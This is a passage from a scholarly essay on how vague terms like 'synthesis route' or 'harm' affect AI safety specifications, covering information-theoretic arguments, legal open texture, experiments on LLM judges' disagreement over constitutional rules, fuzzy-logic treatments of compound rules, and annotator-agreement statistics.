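In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that no specification of harm can be complete. Young measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. Young's theorem is

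I(O; I) < H(O),

where H(O) is the entropy of O and I(O; I) is the mutual information. The proof sketch makes two observations. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A complete specification would require I(O; I) = H(O), which would mean that the specification fully determines O. Both cannot hold, so the specification must fall short.

Mutual information can never exceed entropy, so the only new claim is that the two can't be equal. That claim depends on the assumption that anything external to a specification must contain something the specification lacks, which is not always true. Suppose the true line for aspirin is at text 6, someone other than the author fixed it, and all eleven texts are equally likely. H(O) is then 0.99 bits. A specification that forbids everything from text 5 onwards carries 0.64 bits of information about O. If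 the author learns of the mistake and changes "5" to "6", the specification carries all 0.99 bits, even though O is still external. Similarly, a company can copy a treaty's list of banned chemicals into its own specification.

The gap in this example comes from missing information rather than vagueness. Young defines O as a function that classifies every case as harmful or not harmful, so the theorem's setup excludes borderline cases. This suits epistemicism, the view that the category has a line but nobody can find it, and the specification may fail to match that line. But if text 5 is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the category, there is no such function for the specification to match.

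The paper introduces unclear meaning only later, as "semantic entropy", the entropy of a probability distribution over a term's possible meanings. A term with four equally likely precise meanings has a semantic entropy of 2 bits. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with O if semantic entropy is above zero. The supporting argument requires H(O) to be at least as large as the semantic entropy, but a yes-or-no classification of a text has an entropy of at most 1 bit. Young then infers from H(O) > 0 that the specification must fall short. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could learn the result of a coin toss by looking at the coin. A later abstract, Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, describes harm as an "external, ambiguous concept", but ambiguity is not a premise of the theorem.

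Young also proposes measuring H(O) through human disagreement, which suggests a version of the result that does hold. Let O be the verdict of a randomly chosen judge, and suppose that a quarter of judges count text 4 as a synthesis route, half count text 5 and three quarters count text 6. After reading text 5, someone still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the verdict. The uncertainty is 0.81 bits for each of texts 4 and 6, and the average over all eleven texts is 0.24 bits. No rule that depends only on the text can remove this uncertainty.

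However, a safety specification does not have to predict what each judge will say. A model that writes only texts 0 to 3 satisfies every judge, even though the term's semantic entropy is still 2 bits. Young recommends designing systems that can operate safely despite such uncertainty, and a conservative rule is one way to do so. But Young's proposed measure of alignment, I(O; I) divided by H(O), would penalise that rule. If the true line is at text 6, a specification that forbids everything from text 4 onwards scores 0.45. One that permits every synthesis route and forbids everything else scores 1, the maximum, because reversing its verdicts gives the true ones.

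## Leaving the term open and interpreting it case by case

Stipulated lines, sharpenings, degrees of truth and probabilities all replace a vague term with something exact before any hard case comes up. Legislators often write a vague word like "vehicle" into a statute instead, expecting that some cases will be doubtful and leaving judges to decide them. A developer could likewise leave "synthesis route" undefined and give a moderator or a model the authority to apply it to each text.

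### Open texture

One reason to leave a term open is that nobody can foresee every text. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this problem in 1945 and called it open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor any other fact determines whether the term applies. Waismann imagines an apparent cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have never had to decide whether such a creature would be a cat. Even "gold" has open texture, because a substance might pass every chemical test for gold but emit a new kind of radiation.

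Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. People can agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres, but no definition anticipates every case. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that he was wrong to see open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and to describe vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word. Whichever account is right, an author can already see vagueness in a borderline case such as text 5, whereas open texture shows only when a new kind of case turns up.

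Suppose an author has put the line at text 5, the complete list of ingredients, and a user then asks for a file of commands for a laboratory robot, such as "move liquid from bottle 3 to flask 1". The file contains no chemical names, and nobody could learn to make aspirin by reading it, but a robot with the right bottles would make some. The author's line doesn't settle this case, because the author was thinking of texts for people. According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can respond to a new case by deciding it, by letting the word acquire two senses, or by coining new terms. Some open texture may remain after any of these.

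### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example is from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park (*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, 1958). The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He later borrowed Waismann's phrase "open texture" for this feature of legal language, although his penumbra includes ordinary borderline cases as well as unforeseen ones.

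Hart then argues that logic can show what follows if an aeroplane is a vehicle, but not whether it is one. In the penumbra, he writes, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". The decision can be rational without being a deduction, for example if it serves the aim of the rule.

Hart also describes a judge who avoids this responsibility by listing three features of a typical vehicle: it normally travels on land, it can carry a person and it propels itself. If the judge treats the list as a definition, the park has to admit bicycles and exclude a child's electric toy car, whatever the purpose of the rule. Defining medical advice as any text with a number before "mg" is the same kind of mistake. But Hart allows that a judge can deliberately keep to a word's most obvious meaning, because this may be fairer to people facing criminal charges.

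The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with a case from the core. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe gives little reason to exclude this one. Fuller used the example to argue that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

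A similar case arises if a user pastes in text 10 and asks a model to correct the spelling. The reply is clearly a synthesis route, but it tells the user nothing new. If Fuller is right, clear instances require judgment too, so narrowing the borderline zone would not remove the need for it.

### Exact rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) write that rules are clear but hard to adapt, while standards cope better with an uncertain future but take more effort to interpret and enforce. Loose wording also makes a law easier to pass, because each legislator can vote for the meaning they prefer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite Seana Shiffrin's argument that some uncertainty in the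 law keeps people attentive. Her evidence includes streets where removing some signs and markings seems to have reduced speeds and accidents.

Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts in the United States can strike down a law that is too unclear to guide people's behaviour or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies, and a year later it did the same to a vagrancy ordinance in Jacksonville. A law can satisfy the doctrine without drawing a sharp boundary. "Synthesis route" would probably be clear enough, because most of the aspirin texts are clear cases, but "Choose the response that is most worthwhile", a principle from a public exercise in writing rules for an AI system, probably would not be.

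Vague laws are workable partly because agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, courts follow earlier rulings, and a losing party can appeal. He et al. find no comparable safeguards in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles. The model may apply "harm" only to physical harm in one case and include damage to reputation in the next, with no equivalent of a higher court to catch the inconsistency.

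### Fifty-six rules and five judges

He and colleagues measured how far models disagree when they apply such principles. They took 56 rules from the published constitution for Anthropic's model Claude and rewrote each as a requirement, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive". They used 5,000 real exchanges from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged, yes or no, whether each reply complied with a rule.

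The measure of disagreement was the entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. The result is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. The judges disagreed most often on a rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" (94% of scenarios), followed by a rule that replies must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit (86%). Disagreement was among the lowest for a rule against torture and cruelty (24%) and one about freedom of thought and religion (21%).

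Much of this disagreement may have little to do with vagueness. Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the model supplies one, in a reply that neither recognises nor denies a right to equality. One judge may fail the reply for not mentioning the right, while another may pass it because the rule seems irrelevant. He et al. note that Constitutional AI never checks whether a rule applies to the situation. The 94% figure therefore doesn't mean that 94% of replies are borderline cases of respect for equality.

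The researchers then wrote 12 instructions for the judges on how to read the rules, based on principles that courts use to interpret statutes. They tested the instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement. The table gives the average entropy without an instruction and with the most effective one.

| The reply must… | No instruction | Best instruction | What that instruction was |
|---|---|---|---|
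| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | treat anything the rule does not list as deliberately left out |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | assume that every word adds something |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | treat anything the rule does not list as deliberately left out |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | follow the rule's purpose, or make its parts compatible |
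| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | make the rule's parts compatible |

Guidance usually helped, but no instruction was best for every rule. Telling the judges to follow the purpose of the rule on human control left them slightly further apart, at 0.66. Restricting the permitted ways of reading a rule can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that it cannot. If ten of twelve readings give a yes and two give a no, the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only four readings, two on each side, raises it to 1.

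When given no instruction, all five models tended to favor the broad reading in scenarios where a broad and a narrow reading led to opposite verdicts, although most leaned toward the narrow reading on a few rules.

### Rewriting the rules

A second experiment revised the wording of the rules and kept the same judges. One model judged each reply under all 12 instructions, to imitate 12 reasonable interpreters, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. In one version, the smaller model proposed ten revisions per round and the researchers kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a smaller reward for staying close to the original words. Among the revisions that most of the human annotators thought preserved the meaning, the best ones reduced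 the entropy on the 5,000 test scenarios as follows.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
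| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. A spreadsheet formula does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it complies with the original rule, but it clearly does not promote torture. The revisions settle how to treat irrelevant replies. They do not define "cruelty" any more precisely, so a harsh joke that was borderline before is probably still borderline.

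Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the meaning of the rules. Reinforcement learning on all five rules together passed this check every time, while the simpler method passed for only one rule. The simpler method's worst revision turned the duty to minimise long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers would have little trouble agreeing on whether a reply contains a song, but the rule became this clear by losing its connection to its original purpose.

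The 12 interpreters in the experiment were a single model under different instructions, and He and colleagues leave tests with several judges for later. Their data suggest that agreement within one model is a poor guide to agreement between models. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, yet it was the most stable of all 56 when one model read it in different ways, with an entropy of at most 0.03. The rules about torture and freedom of thought divided the five models least but were among those that divided the single model most. A revision that brings one model's 12 readings into agreement may therefore do little to make different models agree.

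"Medical advice" also looks stable by the single-model measure. The relevant rule forbids "specific medical advice" but permits general medical discussion, and its entropy never exceeded 0.043. That is encouraging for most conversations, but a random sample of chats probably contains few texts like M2, the remark about lower doses for very light people, so the average could be low even if there were sharp disagreement about M2.

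### What a single verdict conceals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept the finding that models diverge but reject the remedy. In their view, He and colleagues treat disagreement as noise, though it may reflect several defensible moral positions. Making the models agree would still involve choosing between those positions, but it would hide that somebody had chosen. They consider agreement among all the models potentially more troubling than divergence, because people might take it as proof that only one reading was possible.

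An Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", because state law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages allude to such acts. A "yes" or "no" doesn't give the librarian the reasons on each side. An American judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Its answer was yes for some versions of the question and no for others, each time with a tidy explanation. A judge would normally compare the possible meanings and publish reasons that a higher court could reject.

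Their objection is persuasive about concealment, but they read too much into He and colleagues' figures. They take disagreement in 85% of scenarios about "humanity's benefit" as a sign that reasonable people differ over what benefits humanity. If many of those scenarios involved spreadsheet formulas, the judges may have differed only over whether a reply unrelated to humanity's benefit complies. They could agree more on that point without losing anything of moral value.

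Consistency also matters to the people affected. Two students who ask the same question should not receive different answers because two copies of a model applied different readings of the rule. A company must either send text 5 or withhold it, so it cannot act on every reading, but it can record that the judges split, which reading prevailed and why. This would preserve much of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues want without making the outcome depend on chance.

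In one content-moderation method, a model judges each text under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts conflict, the system sends the text to the people who wrote the policy. A related suggestion is to reason from precedents, by asking whether a new text is more like one the company has allowed or one it has prohibited.

When moderators follow precedent in a sorites series, the order in which cases arrive can change the outcome. Suppose the company has allowed text 3 and prohibited text 7. Text 4 is closer to text 3, so a moderator allows it. Text 5 is now one step from an allowed text and two from a prohibited one, so the moderator allows it too. Text 6 is then equally close to an allowed text and a prohibited one. If text 6 had come up first, followed by text 5, the same method would have prohibited both. Comparing each new text only with texts 3 and 7 would avoid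 this drift, but it would not settle text 5, which is halfway between them.

### Dickson's critique and a concession

Case-by-case judgment seems far removed from a mathematical guarantee, and some supporters of guaranteed safe AI agree that their method does not suit chatbots. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the original plan but does not claim to speak for all her co-authors, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that any proof will concern a simplified model of the world, not the world itself. He therefore does not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines or chatbots proven never to misinform. The term "misinform" is also vague, since a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

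Ammann replies that a model of the world can be useful without being exact, provided it errs on the side of safety. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it will not infect people, without predicting how often a patient will cough. The predicate "can enter a human cell" is a conservative substitute for "harmful", because it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

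Ammann concedes, however, that for chatbots, "natural language is such an open domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable". The method is best suited to well-understood, non-chaotic fields, such as the control of electrical grids and supply chains. In the comments on the post, one critic complains that advocates set natural language aside when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI when arguing that guarantees are important.

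The concession is about chatbot safety in general. A company might still be able to specify something much narrower, such as never naming any chemical on a treaty's list.

Ammann also suggests that engineers may not need to specify safety as a whole. In one design, a powerful but untrusted controller runs a system alongside a simple, cautious one. The verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than prove that every action of the powerful controller is safe. If that is about to stop being possible, the cautious controller takes over.

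This works for a power grid because engineers can reverse many of its states. But a student who has read text 9 cannot unread it, so the system has to intervene before sending it. In a conversation that reveals one detail at a time, the cautious controller could be a program that answers only from the aspirin leaflet, and it would take over while the student had learned no more than text 3 contains. The developer would still have to decide what counts as too late, which depends on where a synthesis route begins.

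### Whether a guarantee can rest on interpretation

A rule in ordinary language can support a guarantee if a fixed model applies it. In He and colleagues' experiment, each of the five judges always gave its most probable answer, so the same text and prompt should always produce the same verdict. Such a judge could serve as the oracle in a verifier like BEAVER. As with any oracle, the certificate would cover only that judge's verdicts under that wording of the rule, and a different judge might reject many of the same replies.

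A developer could require all five judges to accept a reply, which would be a version of the every-reading rule with models in place of sharpenings. Whenever the judges disagree, at least one of them rejects the reply, so the panel would reject at least 94% of replies under the equality rule and at least 24% under the rule about torture.

Another kind of guarantee covers the decision procedure. Software could require that no text reach a user without a recorded approval, and that any text on which the judges split go to a human reviewer. Both conditions are exact, because an approval is either on record or not, and a verifier could prove that the program never breaks them. Steve Omohundro, who has worked on similar plans for DNA synthesis machines, describes such an arrangement in a comment on Ammann's post, in which a biosafety board decides which sequences are safe and the proof shows only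 that the machine cannot make anything not on the board's list.

The board can decide slowly because laboratories can wait for a sequence to be approved. Chatbot users expect a reply in seconds, so a company could use human review only if the judges disagreed about only a few texts. For text 5, the proof would show that an authorised reviewer had allowed it, and the justification would have to come from the reviewer's written reasons.

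## Compound rules and the edges of the borderline zone

A human reviewer deciding whether to release text 5 can consider a whole rule at once, while a verifier has to calculate the rule's result from the results for its parts. Sharpenings, degrees of truth and probabilities have given matching figures for the single statement "text 5 is a synthesis route", but they give different figures when a rule joins vague statements with "and", "or" or "not".

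### Four compounds

The table uses the earlier degrees of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for texts 4, 5 and 6, and gives the four sharpenings equal weight.

| Compound | Degree, minimum rule | Degree, Łukasiewicz rule | Sharpenings | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 5 is a synthesis route and is not one | 0.5 | 0 | superfalse | 0 |
| Text 4 is a synthesis route and text 5 is not | 0.25 | 0 | superfalse | 0 |
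| Texts 5 and 6 are both synthesis routes | 0.5 | 0.25 | neither | 0.5 |
| Text 6 is a synthesis route and text 5 is not | 0.5 | 0.25 | neither | 0.25 |

The minimum rule makes a contradiction half true. It also gives some truth to the claim that text 4 is a synthesis route and text 5 is not, although text 5 only adds a detail to text 4. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off whenever it is true to a degree above 0.2 that the specification treats a text more strictly than a more detailed one. Texts 4 and 5 would trigger it, although nothing is wrong with the specification.

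The minimum rule does not account for penumbral connections, Fine's term for the logical links between borderline statements. Sharpenings preserve these links because each one classifies every text at once, and probabilities over sharpenings therefore preserve them too.

Łukasiewicz's "and" corrects the degrees in the first two rows. A statement of degree *a* joined with its negation gets *a* + (1 − *a*) − 1 = 0, whatever *a* is. The second compound gets the degree for text 4 minus the degree for text 5, which is never above 0 as long as text 5, the more detailed text, has the higher degree.

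The last two rows show the limit of the repair. Each joins a statement of degree 0.5 to one of degree 0.75, but the first compound holds on two sharpenings and the second on only one. A rule that uses only the two degrees must give both compounds the same result. Fine used this kind of argument against a third truth value and extended it to degrees of truth. His version assumes that repeating a statement changes nothing, so it doesn't apply to Łukasiewicz's "and", under which repetition can change the result.

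If two statements have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both are true is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). The minimum rule gives the upper bound and the Łukasiewicz rule gives the lower bound. A degree theorist who keeps both kinds of "and" has to know how the statements are connected to pick the right one, and the degrees don't include that information.

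### What speakers say about compounds

Some defenders of degrees of truth reply that the contradiction is acceptable. A chemist might well say that text 5 is a synthesis route and isn't one. Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in Language*, took such judgments at face value and still found a problem for fuzzy logic. Speakers rated "A and not A" as more true than "B and not A" even when they rated A and B as equally true, so equal inputs again led to different outputs. The result doesn't favour supervaluationism either, since that theory makes "A and not A" completely false.

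An experiment in Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, also seems to support the minimum rule. The 295 participants, recruited online, each rated how well an adjective such as "tall" applied to eight items, then rated sentences such as "all of the students are tall". If someone rated one student 0.8 tall and another 0.6, the minimum rule predicts 0.6 for "both are tall", multiplication predicts 0.48 and the Łukasiewicz rule predicts 0.4. The minimum rule predicted the ratings best, and for some kinds of sentence the other two did worse than guessing 0.5 every time.

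However, these sentences apply one adjective to items on a single scale. Wherever the threshold for "tall" lies, two students are both tall exactly when the shorter one is, so the probability that both are tall is also the smaller of their two probabilities. Cremers and Kalvelyte prove that, for the sentences they tested, the minimum rule is equivalent to a probabilistic form of epistemicism. Their result counts against the Łukasiewicz rule for compounds like "texts 5 and 6 are both synthesis routes", but it fits the minimum rule and probabilities equally well. They also cite a finding that no fuzzy "and" predicts how well "blue vase" fits an object from how well "blue" and "vase" fit it. The same problem may arise for "tailored medical advice".

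Philosophers also disagree about how much weight such examples deserve. Oms (2010) describes a conflict between the intuition that the truth-value of a compound should depend only on those of its parts and the intuition that sentences like "if text 4 is a synthesis route, so is text 5" are simply true. Jamie Tappenden sides with the first intuition. Smith, the degree theorist, goes further and argues that any adequate model of truth needs this kind of dependence. Donnelly (2025), in *Vagueness without truth functionality*, considers that conclusion too strong and instead attributes the weakness of standard supervaluationism to its lack of structure.

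Fine's later theory changes the logic. *Vagueness and the Connectives* (Holliday 2024) explains that the theory allows someone to assert all at once that text 0 is not a synthesis route, that text 10 is one, and that there is no sharp cut-off between them. These claims are contradictory in classical logic. Fine avoids the contradiction by giving up the principle that each text either is or is not a synthesis route. Orthologic, a system that came out of the study of quantum mechanics, keeps that principle for each text but does not let anyone combine the eleven either-or statements into one complete list of verdicts, because any such list would contain a cut-off. Both systems suit a speaker who wants to deny that there is a cut-off, but they are less useful for a verifier, which needs the complete list.

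### A rule with an exception

A realistic policy might be "no synthesis route unless it is general education". This policy forbids any text that is a synthesis route and is not general education, and both terms are vague. If half of the acceptable sharpenings of "general education" include text 5, the policy forbids text 5 to degree 0.5 under the minimum rule and to degree 0 under the Łukasiewicz rule.

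With sharpenings, the author needs combined ones that settle both terms at once, and the result depends on which combinations are acceptable.

| Acceptable combinations | Share on which the rule forbids text 5 | Every-reading rule |
|---|---|---|
| If text 5 is a synthesis route, it is not general education | 0.5 | block |
| Every combination, equally weighted | 0.25 | block |
| If text 5 is a synthesis route, it is also general education | 0 | release |

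The first row fits an author who takes "general education" to mean anything short of practical instructions. The exception then has no effect on text 5. The last row fits a schoolteacher who counts a bare list of ingredients as a synthesis route only because school textbooks present routes in that form. Two authors could agree on the figure for each term and still disagree about whether to release text 5.

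Survey figures have the same problem. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, suggests reading a statement's degree of truth as the share of people who accept it. In his model, everyone who does not accept a statement accepts its negation, which supports the usual rule for "not". But he points out that the model supports no fixed rule for "and". A company that asks one group about "synthesis route" and another about "general education" cannot work out how many people would apply the whole rule to text 5. It has to ask the same people both questions and keep each person's answers together, or ask about the whole rule directly.

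### Borderline cases of "borderline case"

All these calculations assume that the acceptable lines run from text 4 to text 7. Someone could argue for a line at text 3, because a chemist who knows the starting material can guess much of the rest, or at text 8, because a procedure without a temperature is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to twilight, which is borderline between day and night but has no clear beginning. The table shows how the choice of list changes the share of lines that include a text.

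| Acceptable lines | Text 3 | Text 5 | Text 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

If each of these four lists is acceptable, the author needs a set of lists as well as a set of lines. It may be unclear which lists belong in that set, so the author would then need a set of sets of lists, and so on. Fine sees no natural place to stop. Degrees of truth do not avoid the regress, and he adds that a single number cannot show that something is a *clear* borderline case. A degree of 0.5 for text 5 leaves open whether everyone should agree that it is borderline.

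### Adding "definitely"

One response is to add the word "definitely" and allow that it has borderline cases too. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, describes how this blocks the ordinary sorites argument, which relies on the claim that no text outside the category comes directly before one inside it. To express vagueness, we need only the weaker claim that no text *definitely* outside comes directly before one *definitely* inside. This is true of the aspirin series, because texts 4 to 6 lie between the two groups, and no paradox follows.

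But Wright warns that if the edge of "definitely outside" is also vague, adding "definitely" may only postpone the difficulty. Text 4 is not definitely outside. Suppose we may add "definitely" to anything we have established, so that text 4 is definitely not definitely outside. If this edge is not sharp either, text 3 cannot be definitely definitely outside. By the same argument, text 2 cannot be outside with three uses of "definitely", text 1 with four, or text 0 with five. "Aspirin is a drug" would then be a borderline case of some high order. Splitting the series into smaller steps makes the argument longer but does not block it.

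Some philosophers conclude that the layers don't exist. Wright (2010) argues in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* that belief in them comes from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness. Bolton (2018) rejects the traditional definition of vagueness in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, partly because it implies the layers. Even if they are right, an author still has to decide whether to include a line at text 3.

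Halpern asks the more practical question of whether a person would definitely *report* that something is definitely red. He thinks it uninteresting to ask whether it is definitely definitely red. A company could ask chemists about text 3 on different days, with the texts in different orders. If a chemist sometimes says that text 3 is clearly outside and sometimes hesitates, it is doubtful whether text 3 is a clear case for that chemist.

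### Stipulating the outer edge

Another response is to stop the regress by decision. Fine describes doing this by treating anything that might be a borderline case as a clear borderline case. In the aspirin series, the list would then run from 3 to 8, and the every-reading rule would forbid texts 3 to 10.

An author can stipulate this edge without first resolving the regress. Fine notes that "small", applied to numbers, may be vague at every order, yet anyone can make it perfectly precise.

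He also warns against replacing each vague statement with its "definitely" version, because this can destroy penumbral connections. On the schoolteacher's reading of the education rule, text 5 is either outside "synthesis route" or inside "general education" on every combined sharpening, so the rule always permits it. A program that checks separately whether text 5 is definitely not a synthesis route and whether it is definitely general education will find that neither is definite and block the text. The program should apply the whole rule on each sharpening and only then check whether the results agree.

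### Are mistakes at the outer edge cheap?

A developer might reply that the exact position of the outer edge hardly matters, because mistakes there do little damage. This seems plausible for text 3, where a mistake would either reveal one well-known fact or keep it from a student.

But the number of affected texts can change the answer. Suppose that of 10,000 replies about aspirin, 2,000 resemble text 3 and 50 resemble text 4. Moving the edge from 5 to 4 withholds 50 more replies, and moving it on to 3 withholds another 2,000. Each loss from the second move is small, but there are forty times as many.

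Whether a model is certified can also depend on where the borderline zone ends. The retrained model in the earlier example passed with a figure of 0.9 because, with probability 0.3, it gave text 3 instead of text 5. Adding a line at text 3 reduces the guaranteed figure to 0.6, below the required 0.8. The model then fails because of a text that hardly anyone would consider a synthesis route.

The reply fails at the upper edge for a different reason. A lenient filter blocks a text only if it is a synthesis route on every sharpening. Adding a sharpening that draws the line at text 8 makes this filter release text 7, the first text a beginner could follow. The early details in this example are harmless only because anyone can look up how aspirin is made. For another compound, the starting material might be the one fact an expert lacked. The reply works for a cautious rule about a category whose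 first details are both harmless and rarely requested.

### Choosing a treatment for a specification

A panel of chemists could draw up the list of sharpenings, with each member marking the first text they would call a synthesis route. If the author adopts the strictest line that anyone proposes, a single eccentric member could forbid text 1. Ignoring any line proposed by fewer than 5% of the panel would prevent this, though the 5% is itself a stipulation. The developer should not make the final decision on the list, because a shorter list makes a certificate easier to obtain. The certificate should include the list, so that an outsider who thinks text 3 belongs on it can recalculate the result.

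A specification writer can choose the treatment that gives the right verdicts on the policy's own rules, and leave it to a theory of meaning to explain why people say that text 5 both is and isn't a synthesis route. If a rule has one vague term and the texts grow steadily more detailed, all three treatments can put the texts in the same order, so the writer can pick the most convenient one. If a rule combines vague terms, the writer should ask the people responsible for the policy to judge some texts under the whole rule, and compare their verdicts with the calculated ones. Where the connections between the terms matter, combined sharpenings can record them, with weights if the guarantee needs a probability.

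When the writer has a probability for each term but doesn't know how the terms are related, the upper limit from probability theory can serve as a cautious estimate. For a ban on texts that are A *and* B, this limit is the smaller of the two probabilities, and for a ban on texts that are A *or* B, it is their sum, capped at 1. If the probabilities for A and B are correct, these estimates can't be lower than the true probability that a text falls under the ban.

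## How wide the borderline zone is

A strict line causes few problems if borderline texts are rare, but if they are common, the choice between drawing it at text 4 and at text 7 affects many users.

Researchers who label text for safety usually publish how often their annotators agreed, but seldom the share of items that were borderline. High agreement does not necessarily mean that the borderline zone is narrow.

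### Kappa

Suppose two chemists each sort 100 texts into "synthesis route" and "not a synthesis route". Both say yes to 45 texts, both say no to 45, and they disagree about 10, so their raw agreement is 90%. Each chemist said yes to half of the texts. Two people who said yes to a random half would agree about 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

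Suppose the next batch contains few synthesis routes. Both chemists say yes to 5 texts, both say no to 85, and they disagree about 10, with each chemist saying yes to five of those. Raw agreement is still 90%. But each chemist said yes to only 10 texts, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44, even though the number of disputed texts is the same in both batches.

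Kappa can be lower even when raw agreement is higher. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful replies in mental health counselling, compared a language model's verdicts with those of two experts. The model agreed with the first expert on 86.8% of items and with the second on 80.0%, but kappa was lower for the first (0.327 against 0.387), who had called a larger share of the replies harmful. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found a similar effect among physicians grading mostly wrong answers, and recommends reporting several statistics together.

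### From agreement to width

Agreement between annotators is a poor measure of how wide the borderline zone is, as an early set of safety labels shows. For *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud or bomb-making, and collected 3,000 responses from 15 models. Three trained annotators labelled every response as safe or unsafe, following written guidelines instead of their own beliefs. All three agreed on 2,750 responses (92%), and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.83.

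The other 250 responses, or 8.3%, split the annotators two to one. Let p be the probability that an annotator calls a given response unsafe, and suppose that the three decide independently. They are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so the probability of a split is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p).

At least three explanations fit the 8.3%:

- Some responses divide annotators evenly and the rest are clear. With p = 0.5, an evenly dividing response produces a split 75% of the time. The borderline share is then 0.083 / 0.75, or about 11%.
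- Some responses divide annotators 80–20. These produce a split 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 48% of the time, so the borderline share is 0.083 / 0.48, or about 17%.
- No response is borderline, but each annotator sometimes slips and gives the wrong label. If the slip rate is e, then 3e(1 − e) = 0.083, which gives e = 2.9%.

A response can be borderline even if all the annotators give it the same label. In the 80–20 case, about 520 of the 3,000 responses would be borderline, and the annotators would all agree on more than half of those by chance.

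The explanations are so hard to tell apart because three annotators choosing between two labels can only be unanimous or split two to one. With ten annotators, the explanations would predict quite different results.

| Explanation | Borderline share | Split among 3 annotators | Any split among 10 | At least 3 of 10 in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some responses divide people evenly | 11% | 8.3% | 11% | 10% |
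| Some responses divide people 80–20 | 17% | 8.3% | 15% | 6% |
| Annotators slip 2.9% of the time | 0% | 8.3% | 25% | 0.2% |

If slips were the whole explanation, a larger panel would produce many lone dissenters but hardly any serious division.

Vidgen and colleagues revised the guidelines over several rounds of testing to resolve disagreements about edge cases. These revisions stipulated what the category covers, so the remaining 8.3% concerns the category as the guidelines define it and does not show how vague the ordinary term is.

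### Hard prompts and middle labels

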